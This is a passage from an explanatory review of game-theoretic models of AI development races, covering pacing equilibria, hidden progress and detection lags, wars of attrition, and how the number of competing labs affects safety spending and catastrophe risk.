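A higher hazard also favors pacing, so making a technology less dangerous at every distance from the threshold can lead to more disasters. If the constant hazard in the example fell from 1.1 to 0.4, the only equilibrium would change from pacing to racing, and the chance of disaster within one unit of time would rise from zero to 33 percent. Each firm would be about 4 percent better off, because the value of racing would now be 0.417. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found similar risk compensation in their model of states that decide when to deploy. Safety research that makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold therefore encourages racing, while research that raises the threshold faster encourages pacing.

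If the hazard is constant, patience affects neither the cutoffs nor the effective hazard. If the hazard rises during a race, patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages, which raises the effective hazard. For example, one steadily rising hazard has an effective value of 0.9 at a discount rate of 3. If firms are more patient, with a discount rate of 2, the effective value is about 1.12 and pacing is the only equilibrium. If they are less patient, with a discount rate of 7, it is about 0.46 and racing is the only equilibrium.

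### Future racing as a punishment

Firms that remember past behavior can also sustain pacing with a threat. Both pace until either stops pacing, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh test this strategy with a much wider range of profit functions. They require only that each firm's profits rise at a proportional rate of at least α with its own capability and never rise with its rival's capability, and that the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

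Under these conditions, permanent pacing is possible if and only if both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing at every capability level they will pass through. The two firms don't need to have the same profits.

The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that always races. It is also the harshest punishment possible in any equilibrium, since a firm can always guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing. Above the hazard limit, the threat may not be credible, because a firm that is ahead might prefer to slow down.

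With the original profit formula, the condition for this threat to work is the same as the lower cutoff in the first table, so memory doesn't let firms pace permanently at any lower level of risk than before. But it does make them less forgiving. Under the pacing strategy, level firms that have gone slightly above the threshold pause and return to it. Under the threat, the smallest departure starts a permanent race, which in the example reduces each firm's value by 14 percent and makes a disaster eventually certain. Since both firms would gain by agreeing to stop the race, each might doubt that the other would carry out the threat.

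Abraham and colleagues' repeated game also relies on a threat of permanent acceleration, but a firm that cheats in that game gains a one-round advantage before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond immediately, so cheating brings no such advantage. In an extension where new capability stays hidden until deployment, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

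### Cooperation that is less safe than pacing

Cooperation between the firms can also increase the danger to everyone else. If the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and *r* + λ is less than α, both firms can do better than pacing by taking turns. One races above the threshold while the other stands still, and then they swap. The racing firm's profits grow at the full rate α, which makes up for the time it spends waiting. The threat of a permanent race keeps each firm to its turn. The example doesn't meet the condition, because *r* + λ is 3.9 and α is 2.

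Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for a limit on the chance of disaster that holds in every equilibrium, including ones like this. Each firm can secure at least the value of joint racing. It may secure more by pausing, because its rival also loses everything in a disaster and so has a reason to return to the threshold. If the firms can count on this restraint later, an earlier pause becomes more valuable, and repeating the argument raises the amount each can secure. A path on which disaster is too likely leaves too little expected profit to give both firms that amount, so it cannot be an equilibrium.

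The limit applies only if the firms are level and start on the threshold, *r* is greater than α, and safety advances at more than half of full speed. The example just misses the last condition because its safety speed is exactly half of full speed.

In some cases the limit is also very loose. With a safety speed of 0.9, a constant hazard and the example's other values, the formula guarantees a firm more than the value of racing only if the hazard is above about 14, whereas racing from every position stops being an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.2. Between these two values, the limit allows as much danger as an all-out race. It rules out the worst outcomes when the risk is enormous, but is little help at the levels of risk where it is unclear whether firms will race or pace.

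### If stopping is permanent

In this model, a firm can easily reverse a pause, and a capability above the threshold remains dangerous during the pause. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume the opposite. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and only further development is dangerous, so the danger ends when both firms have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as a race towards an unknown point where disaster strikes.

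If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, every equilibrium ends the race by a certain level of capability. At that level, the danger is high enough that a firm would stop even if its rival had stopped for good. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too, which a firm does not know in the middle region of the pacing model.

But the race lasts longer than the firms would like. With the profit formula from the pacing model and a hazard that rises during development, in every equilibrium the race continues until the hazard reaches α, although both firms would prefer to stop together when it reaches α − β. If α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard rises by 1 per unit of time, the chance of disaster is 86 percent in equilibrium, compared with 39 percent if both firms stopped at the point they prefer.

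### Two firms, a known threshold and profit as the only motive

In a two-firm model, each firm has only one rival to watch and wait for. With three firms, a leader that waited for one rival could lose ground to the other, and each firm might rely on another to respond to cheating. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument in *Racing to Ruin* for an upper limit on capability extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will see it, but they don't extend the pacing strategy in the same way. Gan models competition among several laboratories but keeps each one's research share fixed, which rules out a leader that stops and waits.

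The two firms also know the hazard at every distance and exactly where the threshold is. In a discussion of pacing on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI capability, let alone the level that safety research can handle. Research on climate agreements suggests that this uncertainty could be a serious problem. *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) finds that treaties can easily coordinate countries to avoid a catastrophe if the countries know the threshold that triggers it and have much to gain by staying below it. Coordination typically collapses if they are uncertain about the threshold, but not if they are only uncertain about how bad the catastrophe would be.

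*Racing to Ruin* shows that firms that don't know where the point of disaster lies will still stop if they see each other's decisions. But these firms agree about the probabilities. If one AI company believed the hazard was 0.4 and the other believed it was 0.9, the first would want to race and the second to pace, and neither could tell from the other's speed alone whether it was cheating or less worried.

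Nobody in the model chooses how fast safety advances. In reality, AI developers do some of the safety research themselves, and in this setting each firm would have a reason to leave it to the other, because both would benefit even if only one paid. For example, raising the speed of safety from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the value of pacing from 0.400 to 0.417 for both firms. Each would therefore tend to spend less on safety research than would be best for the two together.

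The laggard's speed in the model also doesn't depend on the leader's, which probably exaggerates what the leader loses by waiting. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't build on American work. A laggard that depends on the leader in this way slows down when the leader does. In the extreme case where the laggard can never go faster than the leader, a leader that paces keeps its lead and gives up only (1 − *g*)(α − β) in growth. In the example, the leader would then gain by pacing on its own at any hazard above the lower cutoff of 0.5, instead of only above 1.0.

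Finally, the firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also considered the harm a disaster does to others. A little concern can be enough to change the firms' preferences. At a hazard of 0.4 in the example, both firms prefer joint racing, but if each also counted the harm to others as a fixed loss equal to 18 months of its current profits, then at the start of the race both would prefer to pace forever.

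Rivals with other motives could be harder to restrain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but a state with high enmity may consider a rival's success almost as bad as a disaster. Under the pacing strategy, the leader lets its rival catch up. This costs a firm some profit, but a government that sees its lead as a matter of national security might not accept it.

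## Hidden progress and slow detection

Firms can pace each other only if each expects its rival to respond when it speeds up, and a rival can't respond to progress it hasn't seen. AI companies may have internal models more capable than any they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore extend their pacing model to work out how long progress can stay hidden before pacing breaks down.

### A secret head start

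In this extension, each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed period *L*, the deployment lag. The rival cannot see the model until the firm deploys it, and the model earns no profits and creates no danger before then. The firms start level, with their deployed models on the safety threshold.

Suppose the lag *L* is six months and one firm starts racing in January. Its rival notices nothing until July, when the first of the faster models comes out. The rival then starts racing too, but its own faster models don't come out until the following January. Between July and January, the cheating firm's deployed capability grows at full speed while its rival's grows only at the safe speed, *g*. The cheating firm gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) and keeps it for the rest of the race, because both firms then advance at full speed.

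With a constant hazard λ, the value of secret racing, again as a multiple of current profits, is

*B*(*L*) = 1/*a* − (1/*a* − 1/*b*)e<sup>−*aL*</sup>,

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ. A firm gets 1/*b* if its rival responds immediately and 1/*a* if its rival never does. Pacing can last if *B*(*L*) is no larger than the value of pacing, 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

In the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.9), *a* is 2.4 and *b* is 2.9, so *B*(*L*) is about 0.417 − 0.072e<sup>−2.4*L*</sup>. Pacing is worth 0.400. Secret racing is worth 0.345 with no lag, 0.395 with a lag of 0.5 and 0.410 with a lag of 1. The two are equal at a lag of about 0.61, or six years if one unit of time is a decade. With that lag, a team that cheated would gain a lead of 0.30. Its profits would be 36 percent higher than in a level race, and its rival's would be 46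 percent lower.

As the lag grows without limit, the value of secret racing approaches 0.417, which is what a firm gets in the single-choice version of the game by racing against a rival that has committed to pacing. A long enough lag therefore reduces the dynamic game to the single-choice one.

### How much delay pacing can survive

The longest lag at which pacing can last depends heavily on the danger. With the example's other values, the formula gives these limits on the decade scale:

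| Constant hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| **5% a year** | None |
| **6% a year** | 0.9 years |
| **7% a year** | 2.0 years |
| **8% a year** | 3.5 years |
| **9% a year** | 6.1 years |
| **10% a year or more** | Any lag |

Below 5 percent, no detection lag is short enough for the threat of a race to deter either firm, because both would rather race together than pace together.

At 10 percent or higher, the detection lag no longer matters and each firm can pace without watching the other, because the added danger of racing is at least as large as the added growth, even if the rival never finds out. At 11 percent, undetected racing is worth 0.385, less than pacing.

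A six-month lag rules out pacing only when the hazard is between 5.0 and about 5.6 percent a year. In this example, a lag of a few months matters only if the firms are already close to preferring a race. Fudenberg and Koh's proof doesn't fully cover the case where the hazard rises during the race and its highest level exceeds the upper cutoff but its effective level does not. In that case, a lag that makes secret racing worth more than pacing still rules out pacing, but a shorter lag doesn't guarantee pacing.

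Shortening the lag, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside each company, can make pacing possible, but it doesn't ensure that firms choose it. Joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of hazard in this extension, because a firm that slows down alone leaves the danger unchanged. The earlier analysis found that racing stops being an equilibrium at high risk because it used a stricter test, which also asked what a firm would do if it found itself ahead. A leader facing a high hazard would slow down.

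The extension also assumes that hidden models are harmless. Fudenberg and Koh cite a May 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, on the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If models were dangerous as soon as a firm built them, a firm that cheated would face the danger before it earned any additional profit. With the example's numbers, racing in secret would then be worth less than pacing, however long detection took. But the firm's rival would also be exposed to the danger, without being able to see it.

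### Waiting for news that a rival has stopped

A pacing firm needs to know if its rival speeds up. In *Racing to Ruin*, where the danger ends only when both firms have stopped for good, a firm needs to know whether its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh's results for the basic version assume that the firm immediately sees when its rival has stopped.

Now suppose that news of a stop arrives after a random delay that averages 1/ω, where ω is the detection rate. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has already stopped. The first firm to stop also takes a risk, because until its rival hears the news, the rival's progress reduces the first firm's profits and the danger continues.

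With the usual profit formula and a constant hazard above α, racing forever is an equilibrium when detection is slower than

ω = *r*α/(λ − α + β).

When detection is faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, unless a disaster comes first. Fudenberg and Koh's example has α = 0.5, β = 0.25, *r* = 0.1 and λ = 1, which gives a cutoff of 1/15. If one unit of time is a year, racing forever is an equilibrium only when the news takes at least 15 years on average to arrive.

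This is surprisingly lenient, since at that rate a disaster would come before the news 15 times out of 16. Stopping first is still worthwhile, even for a small chance of ending the race, because a safe future is worth ten years of current profits and an endless race is worth only about 1.2 years. The example doesn't meet Fudenberg and Koh's condition that *r* exceed α − β. The values from the pacing example meet it, and with a hazard of 2.5 they give a limit of 0.25, or two and a half years on the decade scale. The firms in that example are less patient, so a safe future is worth less to them.

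Fast detection doesn't stop the race at the earliest possible moment, because each firm wants its rival to stop first. The second firm to stop keeps a more advanced technology, and the first loses profits to it. Economists call this a war of attrition. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if news takes a month on average, the gain from outlasting the rival is only about as large as the cost of both firms racing for one more month, so neither has reason to hold out for long. More generally, Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most of the same order as the average delay. Their proof requires that the hazard stay bounded and that a rival's progress always reduce a firm's profits.

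### Doubts about whether the rival would stop

Stopping first makes sense only if the rival would respond to the news. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and that neither firm knows the other's type. A rational firm might also refuse to stop because it believes the danger is low, and its rival would see the same behavior.

Rational firms can stop in two ways. They can stop together on an expected date, or one can stop first and rely on the other to follow. Which of these is possible depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. If news takes two years on average, the formulas give these ranges:

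| What the firms do | Fudenberg and Koh's numbers | Pacing example's values, hazard 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Race forever in every equilibrium** | Below 9% | Below 78% |
| **Either race forever or stop together** | 9% to 17% | 78% to 88% |
| **Race forever with limited probability** | Above 17% | Above 88% |

The limit in the last row falls as each firm becomes more confident that the other is rational. In the right-hand column, if each is 95 percent sure, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 14 percent. The two columns differ too much for the model to show how much trust real developers need. It does suggest that modest doubt can be enough to make every equilibrium a race.

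Faster detection can also make matters worse. A firm that is supposed to stop on a certain date could instead continue until it learns that its rival has stopped. The faster it would learn this, the less it loses by waiting, but if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops.

Suppose each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's example thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach the other firm, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it takes less than seven months, rational firms can once again stop racing, because the rival learns of a first stop soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A small improvement in monitoring between distrustful rivals could therefore do harm, even though a large improvement would help.

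### Knowing a rival's strength and seeing its conduct

Static models seem to conflict with this, because in them knowing more about a rival can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in the race, but cut precautions to win when they discover they are close.

Both effects appear in the version without luck. A team with a capability of 0.9 out of 1 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.45 if it doesn't know its rival's capability, so its AI has a 55 percent chance of causing a disaster. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.2, it raises its safety level to 0.7, and the risk drops to 30 percent. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.85, it lowers its safety level to 0.05, and the risk rises to 95 percent.

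The harmful effect is weaker when luck plays a larger part in who wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1, where *m* is decisiveness and *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, the risk of disaster is zero when *m* is 2, 63 percent when it is 6 and 89 percent when it is 20. This explains the earlier finding that public information is more dangerous than private information only in decisive races.

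Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a historical case where better information might have prevented a race. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

The static model differs most sharply from the dynamic models when two teams know they are level. In the static model without luck, they take no precautions. In the pacing model, two level firms on the safety threshold can pace each other indefinitely over the middle range of risk. The teams have the same information in both models, but in the static model each can gain a decisive advantage before the other responds.

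The models also refer to different kinds of information. In the static models, a team learns how strong its rival is before making a choice that neither can revise. In the pacing model, a firm sees what its rival is doing while it still has time to respond. This kind of information can support restraint even if nobody ever cheats, since each firm holds back because it expects its rival to notice. The results fit together as follows:

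| What a team can find out | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| **How capable its rival is, before a single choice** | The gap is wide, or luck matters a lot | The teams are close and a small lead decides the race |
| **Whether its rival has sped up** | The danger is in the middle range and the lag is short enough | Never, in the pacing model |
| **Whether its rival has stopped for good** | Each firm is confident enough that the other would stop too | Trust is low, and faster news makes it cheaper to wait for confirmation |

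The static result applies best to a final, irreversible decision, such as whether to launch a system likely to settle the race. It also applies when the race will end before a rival can notice a change and respond. The pacing result better fits a long period of development in which companies keep releasing models and can adjust their speed between releases.

Seeing each other's speed could help teams hold back early in a race, but knowing that they are almost level could make them more reckless near the end. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has no finish line, so a firm always has time to punish a rival that cheats. If the race did have a finish, a firm less than one deployment lag away from it could speed up without fear of punishment. The race may also have become more decisive by then, as teams learn what the technology requires.

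## What happens when there are more teams

Each extra team in a race competes for the same customers, may cut corners, and gives the other teams one more rival to watch. In a supplement to their study of two-team races, Han and colleagues extend their model to any number of teams. The same three strategies compete, but a Conditionally Safe team now keeps playing Safe only if every team in its race played Safe in the previous round.

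### Dividing one market

The teams in a race split the same income *b* in every round, in proportion to their speeds. If *k* of the *N* teams play Safe and nobody detects unsafe work, each Safe team earns

*b*/(*k* + *s*(*N* − *k*)) − *c*

and each Unsafe team earns *sb*/(*k* + *s*(*N* − *k*)). With the values from the two-team race (an income of 4, a safety cost of 1 and a speed of 1.5 for Unsafe teams), the payoffs per round are these:

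| Teams | All Safe | All Unsafe | One Unsafe team among Safe ones | Each of its Safe rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| **3** | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 0.14 |
| **5** | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.09 | −0.27 |

Adding teams mainly makes safety precautions unaffordable. Precautions cost each team 1 point, however little it sells. If every team is Safe, each keeps half of its income when there are two teams, a quarter when there are three and nothing when there are four. With five, each loses money. The gain from being the only Unsafe team falls only slightly, from 1.4 points with two teams to 1.3 with five.

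This squeeze assumes that new teams bring no new customers. If the market grew in proportion to the number of teams, five Safe teams would earn 1 point each, as much as each of two Safe teams earns. Han and colleagues raise the income to 6 in their five-team simulations of long races, so five Safe teams earn 0.2 points each.

### Short races with many rivals

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than this income. A prize of 10,000 points over 100 rounds gives each of five Safe teams 20 points per round, so a loss of 0.2 makes little difference. All-Safe is better for the teams than all-Unsafe above the same disaster risk as before, 33 percent, because either way they divide the prize equally. But Safe spreads by imitation only when the risk exceeds

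1 − 1/(*NH*<sub>*N*</sub>*s*), where *H*<sub>*N*</sub> = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*.

Averaged over every possible mix of strategies in the population, a team in a five-team race is equally likely to face zero, one, two, three or four Unsafe rivals. A Safe team gets a fifth of the prize if it faces no Unsafe rivals and nothing otherwise. An Unsafe team that avoids a setback gets the whole prize if it faces none, and a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth as their number rises from one to four. It also gets its share 1.5 times as fast. Counting that speed, its shares across the five cases add up to 3.4 prizes, compared with 0.2 for the Safe team. Safe therefore does better only if an Unsafe team avoids a setback less than 6 percent of the time.

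The table gives the disaster risk above which each statement is true:

| Teams in each race | Short race: all-Safe is better for the teams | Short race: Safe spreads | Long race: all-Safe is better for the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 33% | 78% | 50% |
| **3** | 33% | 88% | 75% |
| **5** | 33% | 94% | Never |

In a short race, extra teams widen the dilemma zone, where unsafe development spreads even though it leaves every team worse off. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one Unsafe team, which wins. If one team in ten is Unsafe, a Safe team has a 90 percent chance of facing only Safe rivals in a two-team race, but a 66 percent chance in a five-team race. As with two teams, Conditionally Safe teams do no better than Always Safe ones.

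The result depends on what happens to the prize after a setback. In the model, if an Unsafe winner loses the prize to a setback, no other team gets it. If the teams that avoided a setback got it, Safe would spread above a risk of about 59 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. All-Safe would become better for the teams at almost the same levels, 58 and 80 percent, so the dilemma zone would nearly vanish. The level is higher with five teams because at least one of five Unsafe teams would usually succeed. The published result therefore applies better to failures that destroy the prize than to failures that leave the market to a competitor.

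### Long races with many rivals

In a long race, only the income along the way matters, so the outcome depends on how each team's share of that income compares with the cost of safety. All-Safe is better for the teams when the risk of disaster exceeds *Nc*/*b*, where *N* is the number of teams, *c* is the cost of safety to each team and *b* is the income they share. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, this can't happen with four or more teams, because the risk would have to exceed 100%.

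Han and colleagues find that adding teams again widens the gap between which strategies spread and which are profitable, but in the opposite direction. By their formula, Conditionally Safe teams gain the advantage over Unsafe ones once the risk exceeds *c*/*b*, or 25 percent, whatever the number of teams. With five teams, the Conditionally Safe strategy would then spread until every team was losing money.

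As in the two-team case, this formula omits the risk of a setback that Conditionally Safe teams face when they play Unsafe. With that risk included, conditional safety spreads only above *Nc*/*b*, which is the same range where it is better for the teams. Five teams in a market worth 4 points would all play Unsafe, and this would give them a higher payoff than conditional safety. People outside the race might prefer a race with three teams, which could afford precautions, or a subsidy that let all five afford them.

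### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

Han and colleagues let each team choose between two speeds, while Gan lets each lab choose how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Gan's race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

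Slower research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, and a year of their work cuts the hazard at every later level by 64 percent. But it also means the labs spend longer with each dangerous model. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of the extra safety work outweighs the longer exposure over the relevant range, so delay reduces the total risk.

The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the amount by which *H* falls if every lab takes one month longer.

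Suppose three labs are tied and one considers delaying by a month. That lab accounts for a third of the danger, so its delay would lower the cumulative hazard by *V*/3 and raise its expected payoff by the same proportion. But arriving later would also reduce its payoff by *r*, the monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, and lower its chance of winning a commercial prize.

How much of that chance it loses depends on κ, which measures how strongly arriving early raises a lab's chance of winning the prize. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, so a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time. If all three labs start level, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance by about κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth three times as much as each lab's other business. If that business is worth 1, the lab expects 2 in total, and the delay lowers that total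 by 0.05, or 2.5 percent.

For *N* labs, this last cost is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. A lab accepts the delay when

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, which is the same as *V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With three labs, the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent a month. Of this, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from each lab ignoring two thirds of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. When three racing labs have settled on their speeds, the value of a month is also 8.3 percent, so one more month for all of them would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

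If a rule delays every lab equally, no lab falls behind in the race, and the labs together bear the full risk of disaster. They would accept another month of delay whenever *V* is at least *r*, which is 0.25 percent.

### From two labs to five

Extra labs raise the value that a month must have before a lab will wait. Each lab counts a smaller share of the hazard it creates, and it has more rivals from which to take the prize. The required value is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Gan calculates these outcomes:

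| Industry | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two racing labs** | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **Three racing labs** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Four or five racing labs** | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| **Three labs, with no reward for speed** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

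Industries of four and five labs have the same result because both reach the ceiling, where safety research gets its 5 percent and customers get nothing. At the other extreme, even a share of 0.06 percent eventually brings progress, because computing power doubles every six months and so grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. A common rule that allowed only a year's delay would do little better than an industry of two racing labs.

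Removing the contest for the prize cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. But that share depends on the order of the changes. If each lab first had to count all the hazard from its own research, the risk would drop to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39 percent of the total reduction. This is because the two problems multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard in effect gives three times the weight to every private benefit of speed, including a better chance at the prize.

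### Scenario inputs and fixed choices

These figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ so that three labs do so in the model. The row for three racing labs is therefore an input, and the other rows depend on it.

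These results also depend heavily on κ. If an early arrival mattered half as much, three labs would spend 8 percent of their computing power on research and face a risk of 49 percent, slightly less than two labs face in the table. An error in κ could therefore change the estimated risk as much as adding a lab would.

If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, Gan finds that a common rule would lower it to 3.8 percent. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are only 5 to 10 percent. At that level, no value of κ fits the assumption about how much computing power goes to research, because the labs would devote more than half of it to research even without a contest.

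The labs also keep the same research share throughout the takeoff, so the model doesn't describe a lab that speeds up when a new rival appears or slows down as the danger grows. More labs "race harder" in the sense that the equilibrium is faster with four labs than with three. In the full-speed scenario, three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months or so. A lab that could change speed might therefore race for the first 15 months and then stop to let safety research catch up.

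Another assumption concerns the danger itself. In the main scenario, Gan divides a fixed industry hazard among the labs, so a fourth lab makes each of the other three less dangerous at any given speed. If each lab instead brings its own hazard, a third of the industry total in the three-lab case, the required value of a month becomes

3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)π.

This is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 again for five. Beyond three labs, each lab slows down as others join. A lab tied with four rivals has only a 20 percent chance of the prize, and a month's lead improves that chance by less than it would in a three-way race. The total risk still rises with each added lab in all of Gan's calculated cases, from one lab to five. Five labs would each work at the same speed as two, but together they would create two and a half times the cumulative hazard.

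### How rivals answer one cautious lab

The number of labs can also determine whether rivals slow down or speed up when one lab slows down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times a lab's other business. With two labs this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold is 3 times the other business with three labs, 8 times with four and 15 times with five. If the prize is worth less than the threshold, the rivals speed up unless they are already at the ceiling.

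At Gan's prize value, a month's lead is worth most to a lab with a one-in-three chance of winning. When one of four tied labs falls behind, each of the others' chances rises from a quarter towards a third, so speed becomes more valuable to them. With only two tied labs, the remaining leader's chance rises above a half, so it has less to gain from speed.

Three labs with Gan's values are exactly on the borderline, so a small slowdown by one has almost no effect on the others, though a large one has some effect. If one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop in risk is 27 percent of the drop from a rule that binds all three.

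### Fragmentation and scarce resources

Gan gives each new lab its own computing power, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that all the firms in an industry share a fixed pool of resources. They find that dividing this pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI arrives sooner, and the risk of doom when it arrives is higher. Extra teams also usually raise the risk in the static model of Armstrong and colleagues.

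Above a critical market size, the harsher race mentioned earlier begins, and firms pursue AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

Suppose a firm values a safe victory at 100 points, a rival's safe victory at 0 and a disaster at −150, and that AGI carries a 50 percent risk of disaster whoever builds it. Being first is then worth −25 points on average, and losing to a rival is worth −75. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be first.

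Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because firms spend some of them on precautions. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

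An additional competitor can also make the race safer if it puts safety before speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project of this kind could encourage private firms to be more careful. They also expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, whereas in Gan's model, whether rivals slow down depends on the prize and the number of labs. Fudenberg and Koh describe the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as an extension of the static race, so it doesn't show how firms would adjust as the race went on.

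### Few models let many teams adapt

Very few models let three or more teams compete in the same race and change strategy during it. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has two firms. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate up to 1,024 teams, but each race in their networks is between two of them. In Han and colleagues' multi-team model, only Conditionally Safe teams respond during a race, and only in one way. *Humans Are More Diverse* puts up to five language models in a race.

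*A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models the United States, China, Germany, India and Russia. Its equations update each country's levels of AI development and investment every month. Development normally grows faster when a country invests more or has a larger share of the global AI market. A country with less than 10 percent of the market raises its investment sharply, while one with more than 30 percent adjusts its investment only cautiously. A country with heavy losses has a 10 percent chance of dropping out each month.

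In ten simulated races, the United States reached the model's maximum return every time, China nine times, Germany seven times, and India and Russia never. The preprint concludes that a few countries will probably dominate and that the others will struggle to catch up.

The equations support this only weakly. "Domination" means reaching the maximum return, which several countries can do in the same race, so a dominant country hasn't necessarily left the others behind. The program also gave a count of −16 races without a dominant country, which the preprint acknowledges is a bug.

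A more serious problem is that investment lowers a country's return in the same month, although the text describes returns as growing with investment. If a country that is behind raises its investment by 0.2, a typical monthly step for a country with a small market share, its return immediately falls by 18 percent, while its development grows only one percentage point faster per month. Catching up may therefore be hard partly because of the investment rule. The countries don't choose this rule to improve their position, and the model has no precautions or disasters, so it can't show when many teams would give up safety for speed.

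### Watching and punishing several rivals

Conditional restraint becomes more fragile as the number of teams grows. If each team in Han and colleagues' model has a 1 percent chance per round of playing Unsafe by mistake, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average with two Conditionally Safe teams and about 20 with five. In a group of three or more, a single mistake is enough to end safe play permanently, because the other teams respond by playing Unsafe, and every team then keeps playing Unsafe in response to the others.

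Under a more forgiving rule, teams would have to distinguish mistakes from cheating, which takes better monitoring. If each team watches all the others, two teams need two sets of observations and five teams need 20. A shared inspector would need only five, but all the teams would have to trust it.

Punishment is also harder to target when there are more teams. Two firms that pace each other can threaten to race if either cheats, and the race then hurts only the cheat and the firm it cheated. With five firms, the race also hurts three others that kept their word, so they have reason to ask that the cheat get another chance. A narrower sanction needs a team willing to impose it. In a short race between two teams, a Safe team loses little by slowing itself down to slow an Unsafe rival. But suppose a third team plays Safe, and the sanction slows the punisher and the Unsafe team by 0.75 steps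 per round each. The punisher then moves at 0.25 steps per round, the Unsafe team at 0.75 and the third team at 1. The third team wins without punishing anyone, so each Safe team would rather leave the sanction to another.

*Racing to Ruin* argues that firms will stop if they see each other stop. Fudenberg and Koh explain that when there are more than two firms, each can stop because it knows the next will follow, down to the last, which would stop on its own.

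Each link in this chain depends on the others. If news of a stop takes a year on average and arrives independently from each rival, a firm with one rival waits an average of one year for confirmation, while a firm with four waits about 2.1 years to hear from them all. Doubts add up in the same way, so a firm that is 95 percent sure of each rival's rationality is only 81 percent sure that all four are rational. In the earlier two-firm example with a hazard of 2.5, racing forever was still an equilibrium at 81 percent, but at 95 percent it could happen only with limited probability. Nobody has worked out the corresponding limits for five firms in that model, but the danger continues if even one firm never stops.

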